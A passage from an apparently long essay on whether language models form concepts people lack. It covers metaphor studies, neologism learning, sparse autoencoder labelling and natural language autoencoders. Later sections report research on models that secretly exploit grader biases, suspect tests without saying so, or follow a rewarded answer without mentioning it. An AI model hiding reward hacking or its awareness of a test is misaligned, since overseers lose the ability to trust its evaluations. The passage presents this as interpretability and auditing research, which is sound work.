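The physicists could explain Urania's detectors because they already knew about optical springs. When people have no ready concept for something, they often use a metaphor or coin a word. Language models can do both, and the results might make sense to other models but not to people. Studies of machine-written metaphors have not found any that only models understand so far. The nearest case is "lack", an ordinary English word that several Google models treated as a request for a short answer.

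### How metaphors work

A metaphor such as "language is a bridge" describes a *topic* (language) as though it were something else, the *vehicle* (a bridge). How metaphors work determines what to expect from a system without a body.

George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that metaphors are ways of thinking as well as figures of speech, and that many of them come from bodily experience. For example, people describe prices as rising because they have seen the level go up as they fill a glass or add books to a pile. A language model lacks that experience and learns the metaphor from text. Wicke (2023), in *LMs stand their Ground*, points out that a system without a body can understand a bodily metaphor more easily once the metaphor has become conventional. On this view, models should do well with established metaphors and worse with new ones that depend on how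 things feel. If a model drew a metaphor from some experience of its own, people would have the same difficulty understanding it.

In Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983), a comparison carries over relations between things and leaves out most of what the things themselves are like. Someone who compares an atom to the solar system means that electrons are to the nucleus as planets are to the sun, not that the nucleus is hot or yellow. This resembles the structure-preserving mapping in Richardson's argument about alien languages. The theory doesn't require whoever makes the comparison to have a body, so a machine could make a good metaphor out of any subject whose structure it had learned. People who didn't know that subject wouldn't understand the metaphor, but they could study the subject and try again.

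Davidson, who doubted that anyone could make sense of an untranslatable scheme, also denied that metaphors have a hidden second meaning. *What Metaphors Mean* (1978) argues that the words in a metaphor mean only what they literally mean, and that the sentence, which is usually false, gets people to notice a likeness. If he was right, people baffled by a machine's metaphor would understand the sentence but fail to notice whatever it makes a machine notice. A translator could still find out how the sentence affects machines and look for another that affects people similarly.

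### Metaphors written by language models

Dong and Yakura (2026) ran the largest of the recent experiments, reported in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. They asked 644 people to write metaphors for four unpleasant experiences, including a boring class and a messy room. Each answer had the form "It feels like … This is because …". One group wrote without help. Another first saw five metaphors from the language model GPT-4o, each with an explanation, and could use, change or ignore them. A third group wrote their own metaphors and got help only with the explanations.

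Another 351 people rated the results from 0 to 100, without knowing whether AI had helped. The researchers averaged the ratings for how fitting each metaphor was and how well its explanation worked. People who saw GPT-4o's ideas scored higher than people who wrote alone, by 3.1 points among native English speakers and 3.7 points among non-native speakers. So readers found the AI-assisted metaphors slightly easier to understand, if anything. But the writers had chosen among GPT-4o's suggestions and would probably have dropped any that made no sense.

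Dong and Yakura also had three models write metaphors with no person choosing among them. They used software to measure how varied and fluent these metaphors were, but didn't ask people to rate them. The best set was 75.3 per cent as varied as the metaphors people wrote alone. When they made one model choose its words much more randomly, variety increased, but 14.3 per cent of the words were gibberish, which they treated as the model breaking down.

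Lugli and Strapparava had a model write metaphors based on ordinary images, and human evaluators classed 92 per cent of the results as metaphors. Recognising a metaphor is a weaker test of understanding than explaining what it means. The other 8 per cent may have been literal descriptions rather than obscure metaphors.

*A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) compared how well 24 people and 24 models made up words and metaphors. The models scored higher in automatic marking. The people bent the rules of the language more often, while the models produced many variations within those rules. If models were drifting towards a private way of speaking, one would expect them to bend the rules more often than people do.

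Some evidence suggests that not having a body affects how language models handle metaphors. When people choose a vehicle for a metaphor, they are influenced both by how words are used and by how the things feel, look or move. Mangiaterra, Barattieri Di San Pietro and colleagues (2025), in *On choosing the vehicles of metaphors without a body*, gave language models the same task and found that how things feel, look or move did not influence their choices. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) reports that GPT models' ratings of 687 metaphors correlated with people's, but less closely when the metaphors drew heavily on the senses and movement. Both results are roughly what Lakoff and Johnson's account would predict. They show that machines miss something in human metaphors, but they don't show whether people miss something in metaphors made by machines.

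Readers may also find a metaphor empty because they know a machine wrote it. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which people found the same metaphors more meaningful when they believed a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them. Dong and Yakura avoided this problem by not telling the raters about the AI.

None of these studies found a metaphor that people couldn't interpret, but the researchers weren't looking for one. They asked models to write for human readers, usually about human experiences, and the models had learned to write from human text. Researchers would have to test metaphors and new words on machines to find any that only machines understand.

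### Teaching a model a new word

Researchers at Google DeepMind have run tests of this kind with single words. A language model first replaces each word or word fragment in its input with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that it has learned for that word or fragment. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word isn't in the prompt. In Mistral 7B, a model that other researchers used for a similar experiment, this means adjusting 4,096 numbers out of about seven billion.

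The main experiments used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model that anyone can download. For each concept, such as flattery or brevity, a stronger model wrote answers that showed the concept. The researchers took 700 questions, with three of these answers to each, and added "Give me a ~concept answer" to every question, where "~concept" stands for the new word. They paired each answer with one that Gemma would normally give. The training data did not explain the word, so Gemma could learn its meaning only from the answers that followed it.

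Training adjusts the embedding to reduce a loss. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, let

$$r(y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model now gives to the answer and $p_0$ is the probability it gave before training. If $y_c$ is the answer that shows the concept and $y_r$ is the ordinary one, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_c) - r(y_r)]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(y_c)\big)$$

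Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sensitive the loss is. The first term falls when the new word makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the ordinary one. The second term falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely than it used to be, so training can't succeed merely by making the ordinary answer less likely.

The researchers then asked Gemma what the new word meant, for example by requesting synonyms or a description of the answers the word should produce. They call this *self-verbalization*. After Gemma had learned a word for incorrect answers, it described those answers as incomplete, incoherent and "like a digital shrug", although it had never seen a description of such answers.

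A model can also invent a description that sounds right. To test for this, Hewitt and colleagues introduced *plug-in evaluation*, in which they replaced the new word in the prompt with its description and measured whether the model's answers changed in the same way.

### The "lack" case

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports an early experiment in which the researchers trained a word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma wrongly replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and gave a list that began with "no", "lack" and "absence". The researchers had hoped for words like "short" or "concise" and took the answer for a negative result.

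They tried the word anyway. When they added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers had averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed about two thirds of the gap:

$$\frac{42.9 - 15.8}{42.9 - 1.2} \approx 65\%$$

When asked for a tiramisu recipe in the form of a "lack" answer, Gemma gave little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The researchers noticed that asking directly for a single-sentence answer didn't produce the same terse tone.

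The effect carried over to models that had never encountered the new word. The median length of Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers fell from 37 sentences to 4. Gemini-2.5-Pro answered the tiramisu question in four clipped sentences, which the researchers describe as transfer "to some extent". They named such words *machine-only synonyms* because the words seem unrelated to people but affect machines similarly.

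Later tests on Gemma count against the possibility that any odd word in that position makes a model answer briefly. Gemma offered "statement" and "record" as synonyms for a word with the same meaning. Asking for a "statement answer" reduced the average to 7.0 sentences, but asking for a "record answer" left it at 42.8, which also shows that a model can be wrong about its own synonyms. The transfer to Gemini is harder to assess because Google built all of these models, and they may have learned "lack" from similar data. The same response from another company's models would be more impressive.

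It is also unclear how strange "lack" is. The researchers judged for themselves that the word had nothing to do with brevity, and didn't ask other people what a "lack answer" might be. Some might have guessed that it would lack detail. In any case, everyone understands the concept of a short answer, so only its connection to the word "lack" is strange. *Gezelligheid* differs because the word is foreign to English speakers and the concept is also less familiar to them.

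### Secret vocabularies and coined words

Daras and Dimakis (2022) made an earlier claim of this kind about DALL-E 2, a program that makes images from text, in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*. They reported that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds, that a longer string of gibberish sometimes produced bugs, and that a prompt combining the two produced birds eating bugs. They found some of these strings by asking for pictures of conversations with subtitles and feeding the garbled subtitles back to the program.

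The research analyst Benjamin Hilton denied that DALL-E had a secret language. He found that adding a phrase such as "3D render" to some of the strings changed what they produced, so they didn't have a stable meaning, according to IFLScience's *Text to image AI has created its own secret language researcher claims*. But he got birds every time from "Apoploe vesrreaitais". A few strings that reliably produce one kind of picture don't amount to a language, though they are like the "lack" case.

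Models also coin words. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, taught Mistral 7B a new word for answers suitable for children. When they asked the model to describe such answers, it sometimes used the words "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily", and defined the second as "making things simple and easy to understand for everyone". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the word it had been taught. They didn't test the invented words in a prompt, so nobody knows whether the model would respond to them.

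When researchers ask models to coin words, the words are usually more conventional. *KoAGE* (2026) tested models on recent Korean words. A single model rarely coined the same word as people had, but in 82 per cent of cases it formed its word in the same way, for example by joining or blending existing words. When models simulated the community in which the word first appeared, that share fell to 48 per cent, partly because they used more abbreviations. People abbreviate too, so neither result suggests that models make words in ways that people don't.

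### How well the descriptions work

Hewitt and colleagues tested plug-in evaluation more systematically on seven concepts. To get a description longer than a synonym, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each new word and had Gemini-2.5-Flash turn the answers into a single instruction. They then gave Gemma 100 new questions with the new word, the instruction or a synonym, and calculated what percentage of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers each one closed. A score above 100 per cent means the effect was stronger than in the training answers.

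| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did almost as well as the new words on average, so Gemma's answers usually contained useful information about what it had learned. The description for "like" did badly. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based it on how often "like" appeared in Gemma's answers, rather than on any explanation in them.

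A high score doesn't guarantee that a description is right, because plug-in evaluation measures only the effect that researchers choose. The training answers for the "wrong answers" concept were supposed to be factually wrong or fatally flawed. The description was an instruction for Gemma to be enthusiastic and confused, or else unhelpful and brief, and often to reply with a single random word or a string of characters. It scored 127 per cent because such answers are certainly wrong, but they are very different from a plausible answer with a false date in it.

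Some of the synonyms may also describe traces of a starting word that survived training. Each new word starts with a copy of an existing word's embedding, and the researchers used "single" for the flattery and "like" concepts. Gemma's synonyms for the flattery word included "unique" and "individual", and its synonyms for the "like" word included "solitary", "lone" and "single" itself. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Surviving traces of "single" would help explain why "unrivaled", which is close to it in meaning but also suits flattery, closed a quarter of the gap for flattery.

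In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) found a clearer example. They taught three larger models a new word for reckless advice about extreme sports, whose embedding started as a copy of the one for "thing". They then asked each model 90 times for a one-word meaning or synonym. The OLMo model's most common answers were "entity" and "object", much like its answers for an untrained copy of "thing". A newer Gemma model most often answered "understand", "lied" and "succeed". Only the Qwen model gave a few answers close to the word's meaning, such as "risky", "careless" and "negligence", though its most common answer was "imbalance".

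All three models had learned the word well enough to recognise reckless advice in new examples, but they mostly couldn't say what the concept was. Similarly, the grandmasters could find AlphaZero's moves but couldn't define its concepts. The researchers who studied the "lack" case say they don't know when a model will be able to describe what it has learned.

### Whether people need new words

In their earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues used the idea of neologism learning to argue that people can't understand AI with existing words alone. They think words survive when they are neither too specific nor too vague. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, and a word like "thing" conveys too little. A full account of a network's arithmetic is too specific, while a statement such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is closer to being too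 vague. New words could name concepts at a useful level of detail in between. A new word, like the subscript M they add to "sentiment", also reminds people that the machine's concept may differ from the human one.

One objection to coining new words is that people often learn new things by combining words they already have into longer descriptions. On this view, researchers only need a method for turning machine concepts into ordinary language, and nobody understands a concept that nobody can describe. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a description may exist for any concept, but reply that some descriptions will be too long to use and too clumsy to combine with other words. Their example is having to do without the word "house".

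The experiments so far give the objection considerable support. In the table, long descriptions beat or matched the new word for four of the seven concepts. Park and colleagues tested the plain English instructions they had used to create their training answers. For short answers, the instruction closed 94.8 per cent of the gap and a new word closed 95.5 per cent. For answers suitable for children, the instruction closed 85.7 per cent and the new word only 69.2 per cent.

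But these experiments favor descriptions over new words. The researchers produced the training answers by giving a model an English instruction such as "Be as concise as possible", so they already knew a short description existed. If a machine concept takes a book to describe, we can learn little about it by comparing a word with a one-line instruction.

Hewitt, Tafjord and their colleagues taught Gemma three new words together: one for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for "likely" answers, which Gemini rates as more probable than a reference answer. People can understand that last definition and still not know what such answers look like. With the new word, 67 per cent of Gemma's answers were "likely", compared with 28 per cent when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead.

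Much of this may be due to brevity. When the researchers asked for a short answer without mentioning "likely", 72 per cent of the answers were "likely" anyway. But when they asked for an answer with numbers, adding "likely" to the request raised the share of "likely" answers from 10 to 24 per cent, even though hardly any of the answers were short. So "short" translates only part of the concept, and nobody has found words for the rest.

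The reply about combining words is harder to defend. People already combine ordinary descriptions, as when they ask for a short and flattering answer, so new words help only if the descriptions are long. New words also don't always combine well. When Park and colleagues used both of their new words in one prompt, the word for children's answers closed only 23.4 per cent of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues found that pairs of words trained in a single form of request scored 52 per cent on average, which rose to 76 per cent after training with more varied sentences. A model seems to need training on a word in several contexts before the word works much like an ordinary one.

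Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, had more success with words for skills. They trained each word on examples that combined its skill with others the model already had. Models could then use separately trained words together without further training.

They also ran a small test of whether a name can be better than a description. The operation XOR compares two binary digits and gives 1 if they differ, while XNOR gives 1 if they are the same. Several models saw three worked examples of one operation and then applied it to new digits. For XOR, adding the name improved their accuracy more than adding a written description did. For XNOR, neither helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common in recent text, so the models had probably had many more chances to learn what it involves. A name can be more useful than a description, but only to someone who has already learned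 the concept.

### Naming and understanding

Hewitt and colleagues say that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. Their position paper gives the example of $good_M$, a word for what Gemma considers a good answer. The researchers had Gemma write several answers to each question and rate them, then trained the word on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. Gemma gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to answers the researchers had requested as "extremely $good_M$", and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not $good_M$".

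People can learn from experimenting with such a word. When the researchers asked Gemma for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* $good_M$, it refused to provide unsafe recipes. Gemma had often given refusals its lowest ratings, so the request revealed something about its standards. People can also use the word immediately, by asking for an answer that is $good_M$ but short. This makes it more useful than Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish" would be if that word only meant "whatever makes the red light flash".

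But a person who uses $good_M$ in this way hasn't necessarily learned to tell which answers are $good_M$, since Gemma applies the concept for them. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves learned more, because they had to find the moves themselves. A fair test would be to show people some answers that are $good_M$ and some that aren't, and see whether they could sort new ones without Gemma's help.

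The same distinction applies to models. Before their main experiments, Africa and Holmes taught two small models new words using only requests of the form "Give me a … answer", then tested whether the models could recognise the concept in new examples and compare examples consistently. These words failed in 11 of 12 cases. Words that the models had also learned through questions, such as whether an example showed the concept or which of two examples showed more of it, nearly always passed. So a word may reliably change a model's answers even if the model can't reliably recognise or compare examples of the concept. The word in the "lack" case was taught only through requests.

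A name can still be a useful first step, even if it explains nothing by itself. Doctors began using the name AIDS in 1982, before anyone had identified the virus that causes it. They could use the name to count cases, compare patients and look for a cause together because they had agreed on signs by which any doctor could recognise a case. People have no such signs for $good_M$, and so far they can only test for it by asking Gemma.

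## Describing a network's internal states in words

Besides reading a model's explanations of the words it has learned, researchers can try to translate its internal activations into English. For several years they mostly did this by splitting each activation into parts and labelling the parts. More recently, several groups have trained models to describe a whole activation in sentences, which are easier to read than the labels but harder to trust.

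### Splitting activations into features

Since a single unit may help represent many concepts, researchers usually use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few parts. They call these parts *features* and the whole set a *dictionary*. Each feature has a fixed direction and a value that depends on the input, and for any given input most of the values are zero. The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet came from a dictionary of 34 million features.

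The autoencoder first turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature values $f$. It then adds up the features' directions in proportion to those values, which gives a copy of the activation, $\hat{x}$. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the quantity that training reduces as

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda S(f)$$

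plus an extra term that some versions need. The first part is the *reconstruction error*, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. $S(f)$ is a *sparsity penalty*, for example the sum of all the feature values, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. If $\lambda$ were zero, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every word, and none of them would need to correspond to anything recognisable. If $\lambda$ is too high, the autoencoder uses so few features that the copy is poor. Researchers hope that the network itself uses only a few of its concepts at a time, in which case a good copy made from few parts should be made from those concepts.

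The features come out of training without names. To label one, researchers show another language model passages that activate the feature and ask what the passages have in common. *Group-SAE* (2024), for example, gave the labelling model 20 short passages for each feature, ten that activated it and ten chosen at random.

A label written this way is a guess from a handful of examples, and it can be wrong. *SAGE* (2025) describes a feature labelled "English negative contractions using 'n't'" that responded only to "can't". *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature labelled as third-person singular verbs that responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Another feature had a label about web development, but texts written to fit that label didn't activate it. It responded to the programming language Dart.

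### Scoring a label

Researchers test a label by giving it to a model and measuring how well the model predicts when the feature is active. In *simulation*, the model predicts the feature's value for every word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In *detection*, the model reads whole passages and picks out those that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, the model reads passages with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the label.

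A label can do well on such tests and still be wrong most of the time it is applied. Suppose a feature is active on 1 per cent of words. Its label fits 90 per cent of those words, but it also fits 2 per cent of all the others. In a text of 10,000 words, the feature is active on 100, and the label fits 90 of them. It also fits 2 per cent of the remaining 9,900, which is 198 words. The share of the label's hits that are right, known as its *precision*, is

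$$\frac{90}{90 + 198} \approx 31\%$$

The label's *recall*, the share of active words that it fits, is 90 per cent. This problem does not show up in many tests because they use equal numbers of active and inactive examples. With 100 of each, the same label would fit 90 active examples and only 2 inactive ones, so 98 per cent of the examples it fits would be active. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates on active and inactive examples, would be 94 per cent.

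*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used balanced sets of this kind, with up to 64 examples on each side. One of its features was active in phrases such as "said in a statement". The feature's label began "Structural elements in discourse" and also included prepositional phrases, which occur in almost any English text. The label scored 0.84 for detection.

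OpenAI researchers warned about overly broad labels in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) and found that the problem got worse as features became rarer and more specific. Test examples don't always reveal that a label is too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the label will probably mention only "Tom", and it will still get a perfect score.

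Labels can also be too narrow. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that its labels had an average precision of 0.85 but an average recall of only 0.64, because they described the examples that activated each feature most strongly and missed the weaker ones. The precision depends on how many of the test examples activated the feature, so it doesn't show how well the labels would do on ordinary text.

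A scoring model may not need the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels. The code that builds these tests tends to mark more words in inactive passages (3.6 on average) than in active ones (1.9). A rule that only counted the marks reached 97 per cent balanced accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for language models that had read the labels. The rule had to be given the number of marks in the inactive passages, but a version without this information still reached 90 per cent on a fresh set of features.

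The labels still have some value. When Chen removed such clues and had a model predict the feature's values, the correlation was 0.33 with the real labels and 0.01 with labels shuffled between features. But a high score alone is weak evidence for a label. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*: autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several tests. They also warn that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well.

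### What resists labelling

Many features never get a clear label. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) reports that just under half of the features in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary seemed interpretable when Claude itself interpreted them. The rest are the natural place to look for machine concepts that people lack, but an unlabelled feature might also be an accident of how the autoencoder was trained, or a familiar concept that the labelling model failed to recognise. A transfer test like the one Schut and colleagues used in chess could help distinguish these possibilities.

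The features leave out part of each activation, which researchers call *dark matter*. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides it into features that a larger dictionary would contain, errors that a linear formula can predict from the activation, and *nonlinear error*, which such a formula can't predict. Larger dictionaries reduce the total, but it trends towards a fixed minimum above zero. The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions, which get worse in proportion to the size of what the autoencoder leaves out. Some of this error might come from concepts that don't correspond to single directions, such as the days of the week, which some models represent as a circle.

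Training autoencoders on a single domain helps only partly. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained them on clinical text alone and found that they left less of the network's activity unexplained than general autoencoders did, but that a larger share of the remainder was nonlinear.

Dictionaries of different sizes also split the same activations into different concepts. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, from autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether the copies of the activations improved. When a feature improved the copies, it contained information that the smaller dictionary had missed. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

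Other features in the larger dictionaries were combinations of features from the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six features, and a blue square activates two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine features, even though they describe the same colours and shapes as the six.

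To find out how common this was, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features instead of on activations. It rebuilt each direction from about four parts, although the rebuilt directions captured only 55 per cent of the variation. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given only descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

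Leask and colleagues conclude that no size of dictionary gives the one correct list of a model's concepts, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. Translation doesn't necessarily need such a list. English has the word "mare" as well as "female" and "horse", and speakers use all three without deciding which is the true unit of meaning. But someone who counts how many of a model's concepts have no human equivalent will get a different answer from each dictionary.

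### Putting activations into sentences

A model that describes an activation in sentences isn't limited to a fixed dictionary. Researchers can get such descriptions by inserting the activation into another model's input, in place of a word, and asking about it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to answer open-ended questions about activations in this way. A researcher can ask, for example, what language a text is in or what the original model has inferred about the user.

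Oracles need training examples with known answers, and researchers can get these only by controlling what an activation contains. They might tell a model to talk about quantum mechanics, take activations from the resulting conversation, and train the oracle to say what the model is doing. The oracle then has to generalise from these cases to ones where nobody knows the answer.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for known answers by translating each activation into English and back. One model, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. Another, the *reconstructor*, produces an estimate of the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the average of $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$, where $h$ is the original activation and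 $\hat{h}$ is the estimate. This is the same reconstruction error as before, but with English text in place of the list of features. As in plug-in evaluation, the description has to work as a substitute for the thing it describes.

The researchers report their results as the fraction of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

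where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always answered with the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The final versions scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so a description of a few hundred words usually preserves most of an activation, but not all of it.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to people, so the two models could develop a private code and still get a high score. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on summaries written by Claude, and penalised large departures from that starting point. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly relying on what the descriptions meant.

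The method has helped to explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as though the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

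The descriptions also suggested that Claude sometimes suspected a test without saying so. The researchers took descriptions of 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any description indicated this suspicion. They flagged 4 per cent of a sample of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 standard evaluations. On 7 of those 10, Claude never mentioned being tested. Rewriting the evaluation questions to be more realistic tended to result in fewer flags. The comparisons are rough, and the researchers warn that the percentages don't show how strongly Claude suspects a test.

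Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims were also more reliable when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. Removing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to reliably show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. A description can therefore contain enough information to rebuild most of an activation and still get details wrong.

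*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) later tested the descriptions on word analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", and found that they reflect how concepts combine. It also found that a verbalizer and reconstructor trained for one model work almost as well on versions of that model that have been trained slightly further.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

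Verbalizers are language models, so their training already gives them a lot of information about the world. Given an activation from the sentence "The currency of the United States is", a verbalizer might correctly answer "the dollar" by detecting only that the sentence is about American money and supplying the rest from its own training. Its answer would then not show whether the other model had encoded that fact.

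*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether verbalizers reveal anything beyond the input text, using earlier researchers' questions about currencies, athletes' sports and similar facts. A verbalizer trained to answer questions about a Llama model's activations was right 64 per cent of the time on average, the same as an ordinary copy of Llama that read the original text and saw no activations. With a Ministral model, reading the text worked better, by 68 to 61 per cent. These questions therefore can't show that a verbalizer reveals anything beyond the input.

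For a harder test, Li and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of people who don't exist, so that it had information the verbalizer lacked. When the facts suited the people's names, the trained verbalizer got their countries right 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts between people, this fell to 3 per cent, and the verbalizer's answers matched the facts that suited the names more closely than they matched the facts the target had learned. In a third version, where the facts were fictional too, the verbalizer scored zero on all six questions.

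Li and colleagues also taught the fictional facts to the verbalizer and not to the target. A faithful verbalizer would not have reported these facts, but this one gave the answer it had been taught 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing may explain the lower figures but is unlikely to explain all of them.

One weakness of these experiments is that the activations may not have contained the facts. A model can store a fact in its weights and recall it only when the text requires it. In a related test, Li and colleagues trained a simple probe on the target's activations, and it identified the right fact only 18 to 38 per cent of the time. The verbalizer may therefore have failed in some cases because there was little to read, though making up an answer would still be a fault.

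Natural language autoencoders have done better on one such test. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used English essays by people with nine native languages. The researchers asked the model Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language, either from the essay or from descriptions of four to eight of the model's own activations while reading it. They did the same for other hidden attributes and tried 32 ways of asking. The model did better with the descriptions for almost every wording. The essay contained the clues, but the model couldn't report them when it read the essay directly. The verbalizer never saw the essay, so the information must have come through the activations.

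Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an experiment that is harder to interpret. They had an AI agent investigate a model with a hidden flaw. The model had learned from invented documents that the systems used to grade its answers had certain biases, and it had then been trained to exploit those biases in secret. Using a verbalizer, the agent could discover this without seeing the training data. But the verbalizer had started out as a copy of the flawed model, so it had learned from the same documents. When it mentioned the biases, the information might have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own training. Either would help an investigator find out what the model had learned, but only information from the activation would show what the model was representing at that moment.

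More training doesn't always make a verbalizer more reliable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used models trained to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and found that oracles trained further on these models' activations could develop blind spots for particular concepts.

Questions can also prompt false answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change an oracle's score by about 10 per cent. Asking whether a model thinks the user is Russian suggests an answer, so an unprompted description that mentions Russian is better evidence.

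### Beliefs and goals

A correct list of the concepts active in a model would still leave out much of what people want to know. As Chalmers points out, the concepts of killing and humans could be active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". A system might also represent a war because it believes one has started or because it wants to start one.

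Chalmers therefore proposes *propositional interpretability*, which would report a system's *propositional attitudes*. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it is hot outside. Attitudes towards it include believing it, wanting it to be true, supposing it for the sake of argument and giving it a probability of 0.5. Chalmers challenges researchers to build a *thought log*, a running record of these attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement (with 80 per cent confidence) that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. Ideally, it would also record the reasons for each entry and the mechanism that produced it.

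A complete log of a system's attitudes, such as its beliefs, is impossible because the list would be infinite. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France also believes, in a sense, that either Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could replace the one about the moon. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active or important. Some of a system's propositions may also have no equivalent in any human language. The log would need new notation for these, which might capture them only imperfectly.

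The features of a sparse autoencoder are a poor basis for such a log. There are far too many possible propositions for each to have its own feature, so researchers would need to know how a network combines the features for "Australia" and "hot" into the thought that Australia is hot. Chalmers describes a partial success in which researchers used one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name belonged with which country. Together, the probes could recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy." A feature also may not be a concept. Claude 3 Sonnet has one that is active when the model is being sycophantic, but people can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, and perhaps a model can too.

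Natural language autoencoders, which appeared a year later, at least produce sentences. In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The descriptions of its activations indicated that it knew even numbers were rewarded and suspected a test. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" and fed the result back into the model, it gave odd numbers more often. This suggests that the description had captured something like a belief, not only the concept of reward. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce it through the public version of the model.

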